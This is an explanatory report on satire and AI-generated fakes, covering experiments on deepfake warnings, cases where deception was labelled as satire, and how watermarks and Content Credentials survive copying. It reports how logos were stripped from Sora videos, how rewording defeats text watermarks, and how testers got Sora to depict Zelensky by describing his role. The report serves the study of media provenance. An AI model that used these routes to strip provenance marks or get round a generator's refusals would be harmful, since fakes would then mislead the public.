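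How much we can trust the main result depends on what participants thought the question meant. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that the design was a "nested fiction", with an invented character in a fake video inside an invented scenario, and they can't rule out that some people lost track of these layers. They respond that audiences judge film characters all the time, and that few viewers would acquit a murderer because the film is fictional. This comparison seems to weaken their case, because a participant who treated the experiment like a film would be right to rely on what the video showed. Their better argument is that no participant's written explanation showed confusion about what was fictional.

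Clark and Lewandowsky say they made new videos because most earlier studies of deepfake warnings used a satirical deepfake that was already public. Participants may have seen it before, and their reactions to satire may not carry over to a serious video. Conversely, a secretly filmed confession to taking a bribe has no joke in it, so these results can't show how much a clearly labeled parody harms the person it imitates.

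### Why a warning doesn't finish the job

A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026), tested whether a warning works better when viewers also have a reason to distrust the speaker. Two groups of 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician driving the car. The warning was stronger than the one in the earlier experiments because it said that the video was a deepfake and also that its content was "likely to be false".

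The warning again lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who saw it still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because "likely to be false" leaves some chance that the accusation is true.

The attempts to discredit the witness had mixed results. The researchers expected British participants to trust her less if she had an Indian accent, but they trusted her more, perhaps because they could more easily tell that a voice was artificial when its accent was familiar. In the other experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered ratings of guilt, but the warning made a bigger difference when she seemed respectable. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the video's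 effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves part of the story unexplained. If the politician didn't hit the woman with a car, readers still don't know who did. People dislike incomplete explanations, so they keep using the one they have. If this is right, satire may be easier to correct than a fake accusation. Once readers learn that a humor site made up the story about charging for park benches, they don't have to wonder who charged for them, because nobody did. That might be another reason the humor flag did well in 2019, though no one has tested this.

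A different explanation is that the harm happens when people see the information. According to *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021), negative political information can provoke an immediate emotional reaction that becomes part of a person's overall opinion. Discrediting the information later doesn't automatically undo the reaction, and the remaining effect is called a "belief echo".

The Dutch communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues found something similar with real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes their experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving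 an extreme speech against immigrants.

Participants found both videos much less believable than genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell, especially among the politicians' own supporters. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not restore the politicians' reputations. These videos are closer to parody than the bribery confession is, because they show a famous person saying something absurdly out of character. But they had no comic framing, so viewers had no reason to take them as jokes.

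The damage mostly disappeared within the week. That is reassuring if people see only one video, but they may see the same politician mocked every day, and American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her.

Other evidence suggests that fact-checks can repair a reputation. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people on fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes toward the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. Perhaps it is easier to clear someone of a specific accusation than to erase the impression left by an ugly speech.

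Dan also found that conventional editing did as much harm as AI, which is another reason to doubt that a process label addresses the main problem. Text-only versions of the scandals in the study did not cause substantial damage, which suggests that a written joke may have less lasting effect than a video of the same joke.

### Remembering a claim and forgetting that it was fiction

All the labels discussed so far appeared just before or beside the item, and most of the questions followed within minutes. In everyday life, someone might read a satirical story in March and repeat it in June. By then the label helps only if the person remembers it along with the claim. Memory for where information came from, which psychologists call source memory, can fail even when the person remembers the information clearly.

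Experiments show that people easily pick up information from fiction, even when they know it is invented. Students read short stories that make claims about the world, some of them false, such as a character calling Sydney the capital of Australia. The students later take a general knowledge test, and some give the wrong answers from the stories, even to questions about fairly well-known facts.

*Learning errors from fiction* (2006), by the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio, tested three ways to keep students from learning false information from stories. Warning them that the stories might contain errors didn't help, and neither did making the stories easier to read so that students had more attention to spare for spotting mistakes. Requiring them to check for errors after every sentence helped, but only partly. They still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed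 while reading, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments.

In related experiments, most people could still say that an answer had appeared in a story, so forgetting the source doesn't fully explain these readers' answers. Many people also thought they had known the answer before reading the story, so the source no longer seemed like a reason for doubt. Someone in the neighborhood group could make the same mistake, remembering the *Gull*'s article but also feeling sure they had heard about the bench fee somewhere else.

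These results only partly apply to satire. The errors in the stories were background details that readers had little reason to question. In satire, the invented claim is usually the point, and a reader who laughs at it has noticed that it is false. The background is probably more misleading. A reader who understands that the mayor won't charge by the minute might still believe that the town has been debating new park fees.

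Forgetting also can't explain the deepfake results. Clark and Lewandowsky asked about guilt right after the video, when participants could hardly have forgotten the warning. If the main problem were that people forget the source, a labeled fake should influence them more over time, but the damage to Pelosi and Buma shrank. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief after only a short distraction, so their experiments don't show whether a label's effect lasts even a week.

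### Does a label spoil the joke?

Satirists could object to labels because explaining a joke can ruin it. Poulsen argued in 2019 that there is little reason not to label satire, because the best jokes are still funny when people know they are jokes. That is an opinion, and no experiment seems to have directly tested whether a satire label makes a piece less funny or less persuasive.

The closest evidence is on AI labels for creative work. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) asked 254 people to read one of two very short stories, labeled as human-written, AI-written or with no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the story, how original they found it or whether they would recommend it. However, readers assumed that a story labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write. With only two stories and 254 readers, the experiment could have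 missed a small effect on enjoyment.

A study of paintings found a different result. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which 565 people rated identical paintings, and liked them less and found them less meaningful when they were labeled "AI-generated". It also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text mainly when they think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work. Social media feeds contain such a mixture, so a comedian who labels a synthetic sketch may lose viewers' trust there but not on a channel where everything is synthetic.

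The wording of a label could change that drawback. Research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review found that people understand "AI generated" as describing how an item was made, but take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that its maker intended to mislead. Those more alarming words are therefore inaccurate for an honest parody. Explaining why AI was used may help. *Unspectacular Feed* mentions a study in which people responded better to a generated news image when the outlet explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave only a disclaimer.

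None of this settles the question for satire, because a satire label gives away the joke, which an AI label doesn't do. A deadpan article often depends on the moment when the reader realizes it is a joke, and a notice above the headline removes that moment. But regular readers of *The Onion* know it is satire before they start, and the people Berriche studied on humor pages happily played along with stories they knew were false. They had chosen to be there, though. Someone who sees the same joke in a feed might enjoy it less with a label, or might not recognize it as a joke without one.

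A label has not always failed if the story still influences people's opinions. When a fake confession makes people think less of an innocent official, that is unfair to the official. But satirists usually want to change how people see their targets, and an audience that knows the story is invented can still decide that the criticism behind it is fair.

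## How can honest satire be told from deception that calls itself satire?

Satirists want their work exempted from penalties for false news, but an exemption also rewards liars who say they were joking. Under Facebook's rules, as Lead Stories quotes them in its satire policy, Facebook showed a story to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it "False". BuzzFeed had found that a debunked article lost up to 80 percent of its reach in the news feed, according to Poynter (2018). A page that kept posting stories rated "False" could also lose its right to advertise and earn money. Most of these penalties didn't apply to stories rated "Satire".

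Claire Wardle told Lever that "bad actors and disinformation agents" call their content satire because they know people will probably share it without the label. The label helps them avoid demotion, even though the audience never sees it. In her guide for First Draft, Wardle adds that it also lets them tell critics that nobody meant the story seriously. One of her examples is a group of Twitter accounts that spread false claims during Brazil's 2018 election. Their names were puns on the names of news organizations and journalists, and their bios described them as parody.

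Wardle doesn't estimate how often people label deception as satire, and outsiders can rarely prove why someone chose the label. One website owner came close to admitting to doing this.

### Real Raw News

Real Raw News began publishing in December 2020. It reported, in the style of ordinary news, that the US military had hanged Hillary Clinton at Guantanamo Bay and executed the actor Tom Hanks. Shah (2023) examined 60 of its reports and found that 57 relied on anonymous sources or gave none.

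In *Hangings, guillotines, and Gitmo*, McCarthy (2021) identified the author, "Michael Baxter", as Michael Tuffin. The site's stated purpose seemed to vary with the audience. When NewsGuard, which rates news sites, wrote to an email address linked to the site, the reply called it "a satire site, exposing the insanity of rabid Trumpists". But in the comments under his articles, Tuffin told readers, "We don't publish fake news". When they pointed out that Clinton was still alive, he said the woman on television was a hologram, a clone or computer-generated.

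In April 2021 he added a disclaimer to the "About Us" page saying the site contained "humor, parody and satire". He told a reader that he had added it "to somewhat indemnify myself against potential legal ramification" and that he stood behind the articles.

Nobody has counted how many readers believed Tuffin. People shared one false story nearly 20,000 times on Twitter and Facebook, and a fundraising page for the site collected more than $10,000. The donations are stronger evidence of belief than the shares, because Tuffin was telling his readers he was a reporter.

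Media Bias/Fact Check classifies Real Raw News as satire because it accepts any site's own satire disclaimer. But PolitiFact debunked more than a dozen of the site's claims, and Facebook eventually removed the site's page for breaking rules about Covid-19. The case is therefore good evidence that people use satire disclaimers as legal cover, but weaker evidence that the disclaimers prevent demotion.

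### Politicians who say they were joking

Politicians can also defend posts as satire when the posts carry no disclaimer. On Donald Trump's Truth Social account, Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, counted 36 posts that used AI between his January inauguration and late October. Of these, 21 promoted Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three supported his positions on issues. When a reporter mentioned that some Catholics disliked an image of him as pope, Trump replied, "They can't take a joke?" and said that somebody else had made it "in fun". House Speaker Mike Johnson defended a video of Trump dumping feces on protesters by saying that the president was "using satire to make a point".

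Much of this is ordinary political mockery. Nobody is likely to mistake the feces video for news footage, or to take literally another video that shows Trump's budget director as the Grim Reaper. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians in scenes just as crude, and politicians are entitled to make fun of their opponents.

Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, is more suspicious. She told Tuquero that the videos attract attention and that Trump, if challenged, "gets to say they were simply a joke, parody, or satire". His most shared AI post was a deepfake of two Democratic leaders, one in a sombrero and a handlebar mustache. The costume was absurd, but Republicans were seriously making the false claim behind it, that Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free healthcare. Another video showed Nancy Pelosi talking about losing access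 to insider information, although nobody has proved she engaged in insider trading.

Both interpretations can be right about the same post, because an absurd scene can carry a serious accusation. "It was a joke" is a reasonable reply to the objection that the scene never happened, but it doesn't answer the objection that the accusation is false.

Sometimes it's hard to find a joke. In September 2025 Trump posted, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds that cure diseases. When asked what he had meant to communicate, his press secretary said that he likes to share memes and videos, which leaves open whether he thought the segment was funny, useful or real.

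### *The Babylon Bee* and Snopes

In March 2018 *The Babylon Bee* joked that CNN had bought an industrial washing machine to spin the news. Snopes fact-checked the story, and Facebook warned the *Bee*'s founder, Adam Ford, that "repeat offenders" would lose reach and advertising income (The Washington Times, 2018). Facebook called the warning a mistake the next day. Ford told Poynter that the *Bee* identified itself as satire on every page and in all its social media bios.

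A more difficult dispute followed in July 2019. Erica Thomas, a Black state legislator in Georgia, said a man in a Publix supermarket had told her to go back where she came from. The man admitted cursing at her but denied saying that. The *Bee* moved the incident to Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain, and had Thomas later clarify that an employee had actually said "my pleasure". Snopes' *Did a Georgia Lawmaker Claim a Chick-Fil-A Employee Told Her To Go* (2019) questioned in its subheading whether "fanning the flames of controversy and muddying the details" counted as satire. The *Bee* hired a law firm. Snopes then removed the subheading and said it hadn't meant to accuse the *Bee* of trying to deceive people, according to Religion News Service.

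The *Bee* had a strong case. It openly called itself satire, its joke had an obvious target, and Snopes could have explained what was true without guessing at motives. The *Bee*'s business was also at risk. Chief executive Seth Dillon said social networks had relied on fact-checkers to identify fake news, so being grouped with it "could put our business in jeopardy", as Catholic News Agency's *Why the 'fact-checking' of Christian satire worries this Catholic writer* reports. Facebook's warning the year before had shown that this could happen.

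Snopes had found dozens of people who believed the story. Jeremy Littau, a journalism professor at Lehigh University, told Religion News Service that far fewer Americans knew about the real incident than about the subjects of television satire, so the *Bee* was "asking a lot of the audience". Snopes also argues that its fact-checks are for people who don't recognize a joke, even when it is obvious to everyone else.

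The comments Snopes collected show why the correction mattered. Several people were furious with Thomas for making up an accusation of racism. They understood the *Bee*'s criticism of her, but they believed it because of a retraction the *Bee* had invented.

Littau thought both sides had behaved badly, which seems fair, although Snopes's mistake was easier to fix. Snopes was right to check the story but wrong to speculate about whether it was really satire. The definition in Snopes's *Labeled Satire* avoids that problem because it does not distinguish "real" satire from other content labeled as satire.

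### The Fauxy and Boom Live

In September 2022 the Indian satire site The Fauxy sent a legal notice to the fact-checking site Boom Live, accusing it of damaging The Fauxy's reputation by labeling an article fake. Chopra and colleagues reported the dispute but don't identify the article. Early that month, though, Boom had checked a Fauxy story in which Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, said that "India must get hit by a recession to show inclusivity".

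The Fauxy could point to the silliness of the quotation it invented for Raghuram Rajan and to a website disclaimer telling readers not to mistake its articles for the truth. Boom's editor, Jency Jacob, said that his site usually leaves satire alone but makes exceptions when the disclaimers are inadequate and many people believe the story. *Raghuram Rajan Did Not Say India Should Be In Recession* (Kudrati, 2022) quotes several users who mocked Rajan for the remark. Rajan, who also had a reputation to protect, told Boom that he had never said it.

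Boom rated the claim false and sensibly attributed it to "users of social media" instead of The Fauxy, although it also said that others had accused The Fauxy of spreading misinformation "under the garb of satire". Alam (2022), in *No, former RBI governor Raghuram Rajan never said India must be hit*, checked the same quotation for another Indian site, NewsMeter, and named The Fauxy as one of the sources of the false claim. A satirist has much more reason to object to NewsMeter's attribution than to Boom's.

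### Where each test goes wrong

Lead Stories calls an untrue story satire if it is funny, mocks people or ideas, and would strike a reasonable person as a joke. Fact-checkers and critics also consider what the maker says, where the disclaimer is, who makes money, and what happens when readers are fooled. Each of these tests is wrong in some cases.

Asking makers what they intended is simple, but they can easily lie. Real Raw News would pass this test because of its reply to NewsGuard. Even an honest answer may not settle the matter, since fooling people is "part of the fun" for some satirists, as R. Kelly Garrett told Shah.

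A visible disclaimer is harder to fake. When a false story looks like news, Lead Stories expects the disclaimer to be visible without scrolling or clicking. Real Raw News would fail that test, but Christopher Blair would pass because he put disclaimers at the top of every post. *'Nothing on this page is real'* (Saslow, 2018) reports that his site already had 14 less obvious disclaimers before he added those. His traffic kept growing, and most of the people sharing his stories didn't recognize them as satire. A strict disclaimer rule would also classify Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 essay that suggested eating the children of the Irish poor, as deception. The humorist Andy Borowitz, who labels his own columns at the top, told Poynter (2017) that many of Swift's readers took it literally.

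The test of whether a reasonable reader would see the joke gives the most protection to the least believable lies. The law professor Samantha Barbas told McCarthy that the headline "Hillary Clinton Hanged at Gitmo" is "obviously fake". By this test, Real Raw News is better protected than the *Bee*, whose story about Thomas was quite believable.

It is also unclear who counts as reasonable. On his sites, Blair tells critics who think his stories could fool "reasonable people" to buy a sense of humor, Egypt Independent reports. Saslow describes Shirley Chapian, a 76-year-old in Nevada who believed Blair's claim that Michelle Obama and Chelsea Clinton had given Trump the finger at a White House ceremony. Chapian was badly informed, but her belief wasn't strange, because she followed more than 2,500 conservative pages and the story matched what she saw there every day.

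Requiring satire to criticize a target works well against some of Blair's stories. In 2017 one of his sites claimed that La David Johnson, an American soldier killed in Niger, was a deserter. Bethania Palma, a reporter at Snopes, told Poynter that the story had "no satirical value". But Real Raw News would pass this test because it constantly attacks powerful people. Harmless nonsense would fail it. One example is a parody site's story about a Ugandan man whose farts killed mosquitoes, a version of which the British tabloid *The Sun* published. Lead Stories makes an exception for funny fiction without a target if the publisher clearly presents it as fiction.

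Judging motive by profit would clear Blair's post about Obama and Clinton and cast suspicion on many legitimate satirists. Blair made as much as $15,000 in a good month, but that post carried no ads and earned him nothing, even though Saslow estimates that hundreds or thousands of people believed it. Honest satire sites that sell ads also earn money from visitors who miss the joke.

Blair also does well on the test of correcting misreadings. Soon after that post went viral, he added a prominent comment that identified the women in the photograph as two of Trump's aides and ended "Congratulations, stupid". His followers then insulted Chapian, who went on believing the story. Blair also apologized for the article about Johnson. *The Onion* would do worse on this test, because it responded to the Fars News Agency's mistake with another joke.

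Failing to correct a misreading is therefore weak evidence of deception. Telling a doubtful reader that the story is true, as Tuffin did dozens of times, is much stronger evidence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a comedian who stays in character, as Stephen Colbert almost always did, might do the same.

Combining the tests makes cheating harder. Real Raw News hid its disclaimer and vouched for its stories, which together are enough to call it deceptive. Blair remains a difficult case because he writes for two audiences. His liberal followers know the stories are invented and enjoy watching conservatives believe them. Palma says this isn't satire, because Blair's group finds it funny that people are fooled. But the same post seems to be satire for his followers and a hoax on everyone else until he reveals the joke.

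### Judging the person who shares it

People can judge someone who repeats Blair's stories without first deciding whether Blair is a satirist or a deceiver. In February 2025 his page, America's Last Line of Defense, claimed that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had stopped yearly payments to Barack Obama for the use of the name "Obamacare". AAP FactCheck's *Satire about US DOGE blocking $39m Obama payment tricks users* reports that the original Facebook post had a small satire disclaimer. On November 9, Trump posted a graphic making the same claim and commented, "WOW!" PolitiFact's *Is Obama getting royalties from Obamacare* (2025) reports that Blair's page celebrated that the president had shared "one of our most popular stories ever".

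Trump presented the claim as fact, and it was false whatever Blair had meant by it. Whether Trump believed it determines only whether he was spreading misinformation or disinformation.

Some fact-checkers build this distinction into their ratings. Snopes uses "Originated as Satire" for satire that someone has stripped of some of its markings and posted elsewhere, and Lead Stories rates copies "False" when other sites present them as real. With these ratings, neither organization blames the original author.

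People who make satire may still share some responsibility when others pass it off as fact. AAP FactCheck's *An Elon Musk ABC boycott is 'satire'* describes a man who put a "satire" disclaimer over his images and said he wasn't responsible for people who shared his content without one. That is mostly fair, since he can't control what others post. But AAP had already debunked posts that used his work without the label, so he had reason to make the label harder to separate from the images.

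The maker and the sharer are hardest to treat separately when someone shares the original link. Many people who were angry with Erica Thomas had linked to the *Bee*'s own article and added their comments above it. Penalizing the link would have reduced the *Bee*'s audience because of what its readers wrote. Correcting the readers' posts would have been fairer, but would have required finding them first.

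## What can generators and watermarks attach to a piece of fiction, and what survives copying?

An AI generator can automatically mark everything it produces before anyone can share it without a caption, whereas a satirist who adds disclaimers by hand has to remember to do it every time. Suppose the *Harbor Gull* generates a ten-second video of the mayor collecting coins from a park bench, and the generator adds a visible watermark, Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. These marks work differently, so the same kind of copying can destroy one and leave another intact.

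### How the markers get into a file

A generator adds a visible watermark by drawing a logo over the finished frames. Viewers can read it without software, but they need to know what it means. On videos from Sora 2, which OpenAI released in September 2025, the logo was a small cloud with cartoon eyes and the word "Sora". It moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out than a logo that stays in a corner. OpenAI's still images have no visible mark by default. According to OpenAI's help page, users who want one have to ask for it in the prompt.

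Content Credentials are a signed record of which tool produced a file and when. The generator writes the record, computes a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs both with a key that only its company holds. Software that reads the credentials checks the signature, recalculates the fingerprint to see whether the contents have changed, and displays the record. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, checking an image returns the signing company's name, the model, the time of creation to the second, and the verdict "trusted".

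The signature on a file's credentials makes them hard to alter without detection, but it doesn't stop people from deleting them, and a file that has lost its credentials looks just like one that never had any.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After the generator finishes a picture, the encoder changes its pixels very slightly. The decoder can later score any picture without seeing the original, and the software reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. The engineers train the networks on deliberately distorted pictures so that the decoder learns to find the watermark in damaged copies.

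Google's published tests set the detection threshold so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. A lower threshold would catch more damaged copies but also flag more genuine photographs. A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see. StegaStamp, a rival system, survived added noise in practically every test, but human raters noticed more flaws in its images than in those of any other system.

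### Following the clip from copy to copy

Nobody seems to have tested a single video with all these markers under every common kind of copying, so the table combines separate tests of Sora, SynthID and other systems. Most of the evidence on invisible watermarks comes from still images.

| Step | Visible watermark | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official download | Kept | Kept | Kept in stills |
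| Saving from a browser | No test found | Lost | No test found |
| Cropping | No test found | Probably lost | Google's usually kept in stills, Meta's often lost |
| Recompression | No test found | No test found, but OpenAI warns that converting a file can remove them | Usually kept in stills, less reliable if heavy |
| Screen recording | No test found | No test found, but a recording is a new file | No test found |
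| Reposting | Kept on three viral clips | Lost on X | Kept in some stills on X |

The difference between the first two rows comes from a quick test of Sora in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A video saved with the download button kept its credentials intact, but the same video saved through the browser's menu had none. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, similarly found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploading it to another platform was enough to remove the metadata that many platforms use to decide what to label. A fan who saves the *Gull*'s clip to show friends could therefore strip its credentials without knowing they exist.

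Mantzarlis also found that cropped videos escaped platforms' labels. Invisible watermarks are designed to survive such edits, with mixed success. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 everyday ways, such as changing the colors, rotating the picture or adding text. When the strength of each change was random, the decoder found the mark in 99.98 percent of cases. When they combined several changes at their most severe settings, it found the mark in 98 percent.

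Google ran those tests itself, on a version of SynthID that it offers to partners. Reuters journalists got a much worse result from Content Seal, the invisible watermark Meta uses. According to their story, which GDN Online carried in July 2026, Meta's detector recognized all 40 images the journalists generated, but missed 55 percent once the images were cropped to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. The two results don't prove that Google's watermark is better, because Google may have tested gentler crops.

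Platforms usually compress videos when people upload them, and messaging apps compress them again when people forward them. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, warns that SynthID, Google's watermarking system, can fail on very compressed or heavily edited material. People also often share funny things by photographing a screen, and EBU (2026) describes a case in which the detector didn't recognize a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

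Screenshots seem to be less of a problem. In the summer of 2026, people shared a fake image of Mitch McConnell, a US senator who had been in the hospital. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after users took screenshots of the image and posted them on several platforms. This is one success, chosen because it made the news, and it doesn't show whether a watermark in a video survives re-recording.

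The best independent evidence on reposting comes from Ali (2026), a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali examined 200 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in the week after the model's release in April. None still had Content Credentials, because X removes such metadata. OpenAI's checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the images.

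The checker found the watermark in only 36 of the 200 images, or 18 percent, but OpenAI was just beginning to use it. All 36 were among the 55 images posted on or after April 25. The other 19 may never have had a watermark, or copying may have destroyed it, so the survival rate can't be calculated from this study. The results do show that the watermark can survive an upload that deletes the credentials. The checker found no watermark in 200 real photographs, although with a sample that small the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1.8 percent.

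Content Credentials contain the most information but are the easiest to lose. The invisible watermark lasts longer, but it helps only people who are suspicious enough to check. Someone scrolling through the neighborhood group would see only the visible watermark, so it is the most useful of the three against careless resharing.

### What happened to Sora 2's safeguards

Sora 2 is the best-documented attempt to combine markers. At launch, every video had a moving logo and Content Credentials. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a picture or soundtrack back to Sora, but the public couldn't use them.

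Within days, websites were offering to remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found about half a dozen and tested three, which each removed it in seconds. For the NewsGuard report *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tried a free tool that took about four minutes and left a slight blur where the logo had been. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable because the same thing had happened with earlier generators.

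One video that circulated without a logo shows a woman on the subway proposing to a stranger, who accepts. One copy got almost five million likes on TikTok. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, said many usually savvy commenters believed it. Nobody has established who made this copy or whether they removed a logo on purpose.

Sora videos could also mislead people with the logo still on them. In early October 2025, three Sora videos went viral as supposed proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed antifascist protesters. According to Rubinson and Chomnalez, the videos still had the logo and got millions of views, yet many users seemed to believe they were real. Some viewers may have missed the logo, and others may not have known what Sora was. In a test that The Decoder describes, a chatbot mistook the logo for the name of a news organization, "Sora News".

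Farid and Tobac both think companies should keep using watermarks even though people can remove them. For satire, the removal websites weaken their case less than one might expect, because most of the people who shared the kangaroo or the giant wave had no reason to spend four minutes erasing a logo. A logo in those pictures would probably have stayed there. A determined liar will still remove one, as the creator of the Basin Creek retirement village did.

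AP (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI was shutting down Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and website and September 24 for the API, through which other companies' software used the model. Videos that people had already copied elsewhere can keep circulating.

PolitiFact traced the Basin Creek videos through the Sora app. The shutdown also prevents fact-checkers from searching the app for this kind of context, and OpenAI says it will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final period for exporting it.

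### One watermark for many companies

When Sora 2 came out, SynthID was mainly a watermark for Google's own products. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It also kept using Content Credentials, and on July 31 it extended the watermark to audio.

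Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in May that the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were also adopting SynthID. By July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also listed Apple and the chipmaker NVIDIA as partners.

Checking for the watermark became easier too. On October 7, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website where anyone can upload a file. It covers pictures, video and audio, and recognizes watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Before that, people had to know which company's checker to try. (Asking a chatbot to do the checking can be less reliable, since The Intercept (2026) got contradictory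 answers from Google's Gemini about a single image.)

Google now says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). A year earlier, Gowal and colleagues reported over ten billion images and video frames. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the number has clearly grown a lot. Between the two counts, Google announced that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with its tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026).

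The lack of a watermark proves very little. When OpenAI's checker finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, because the file could be too old, too damaged or from another company's generator. Farid expects that someone will always release a model without such safeguards, and anyone who wants to deceive can use it.

AI-written parody can now also have a watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the company began introducing one in October 2026 to comply with European law. Text watermarks generally make some word choices slightly more likely, which creates a pattern that software can detect in a long enough passage. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of other text.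 Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17 percent.

This watermark would probably survive if someone republished an AI-written *Gull* article word for word, but rewriting the article, as Yangtse.com did with the story about Kim Jong Un, could easily destroy it. A headline alone is much too short to test for the watermark.

### What the markers can't say about a joke

These markers record how someone made a file, but not whether they meant it as a joke. The same generator would put identical watermarks on the *Gull*'s video of the mayor and a fraudster's video of the same mayor taking a bribe. According to OpenAI's help page, its checker can't show why somebody made an item or whether it appears in the right context.

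A sketch filmed with actors normally has none of these markers, because no generator produced it. Better watermarks would have made no difference to the Maithili wedding comedy or the Iraqi sketch about a bandaged leg.

Content Credentials could make a staged clip more misleading. Camera manufacturers and news organizations are adopting C2PA, the standard behind these credentials, to show where their pictures came from. If a comedian films a fake wedding with a camera that supports the standard, the credentials will correctly show that it is camera footage. Someone who passes the clip off as news could then point to a valid signature.

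The metadata terms that generators commonly use to label a picture's origin include none that means "satire" or "fiction". These "Digital Source Type" terms describe how a picture was made, for example with a camera or a trained AI model. They come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for the information attached to news photographs. According to IPTC, Google and OpenAI put the terms inside their Content Credentials, while Meta puts them in a different part of the file. Some platforms read only one of these places. A publisher can type "this is satire" into the caption field of a photograph's metadata, but software can't rely on every humor site to do this or to use the same words.

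A watermark can have enough room for a satire label. The version of SynthID that Gowal and colleagues tested can hold a hidden code of 136 bits, and the word "satire" takes up only 48 in ordinary text encoding. Deciding whose labels to trust is harder.

OpenAI can credibly say that its model made a picture, but only the user knows what they intended, and they may lie about it. Michael Tuffin of Real Raw News would presumably tick a "satire" box too. Even an honest answer can stop being accurate once somebody else posts the picture.

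The publisher is probably the most credible source for a satire label. If *The Onion* signed its pictures with credentials that included the word "satire", readers could confirm that the label came from *The Onion* and not from somebody hoping to avoid a fact-check. A reliable date on the signature would also help with Black Dot Research's worry about people who call their posts satirical only after being caught. A signature from the *Harbor Gull* would prove less, since few people know whether the *Gull* is honest. A screenshot of a signed picture would lose the credentials, including the label and the date.

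### Should a generator depict real politicians?

A generator can avoid the problem of lost markers by refusing to make the picture. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University's journalism school, asked six generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. The table shows the results for five of them, from CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

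| Generator | Depictions of public figures |
|---|---|
| Sora | Only people who had made their likeness available |
| ChatGPT | About half of the 15 |
| Gemini | Several, including Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, after a rule change that month |
| Meta AI | Refused only Swift |
| Grok | Refused nobody |

Meta AI and Grok each generated a picture meant to show Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, but neither picture looked like him. These results are more than a year old, and the Gemini row shows how quickly the rules can change.

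If a generator refuses to make a picture, there is nothing to reshare without its context. If every tool had followed a rule like Sora's, it would have prevented Eliot Higgins's pictures of Trump's arrest and the cloned voice of Kamala Harris. But people can get around such rules. The detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release. Rubinson and Chomnalez found that Sora blocked Volodymyr Zelensky's name but, on one day, produced a man who looked like him when they described his role instead. OpenAI had apparently fixed this by the following week.

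The rule about famous faces also didn't cover most of what people might mistake for news, including the kangaroo video. Rubinson and Chomnalez gave Sora 20 false claims that didn't name a public official, and it made convincing videos of 16. One showed an unnamed election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

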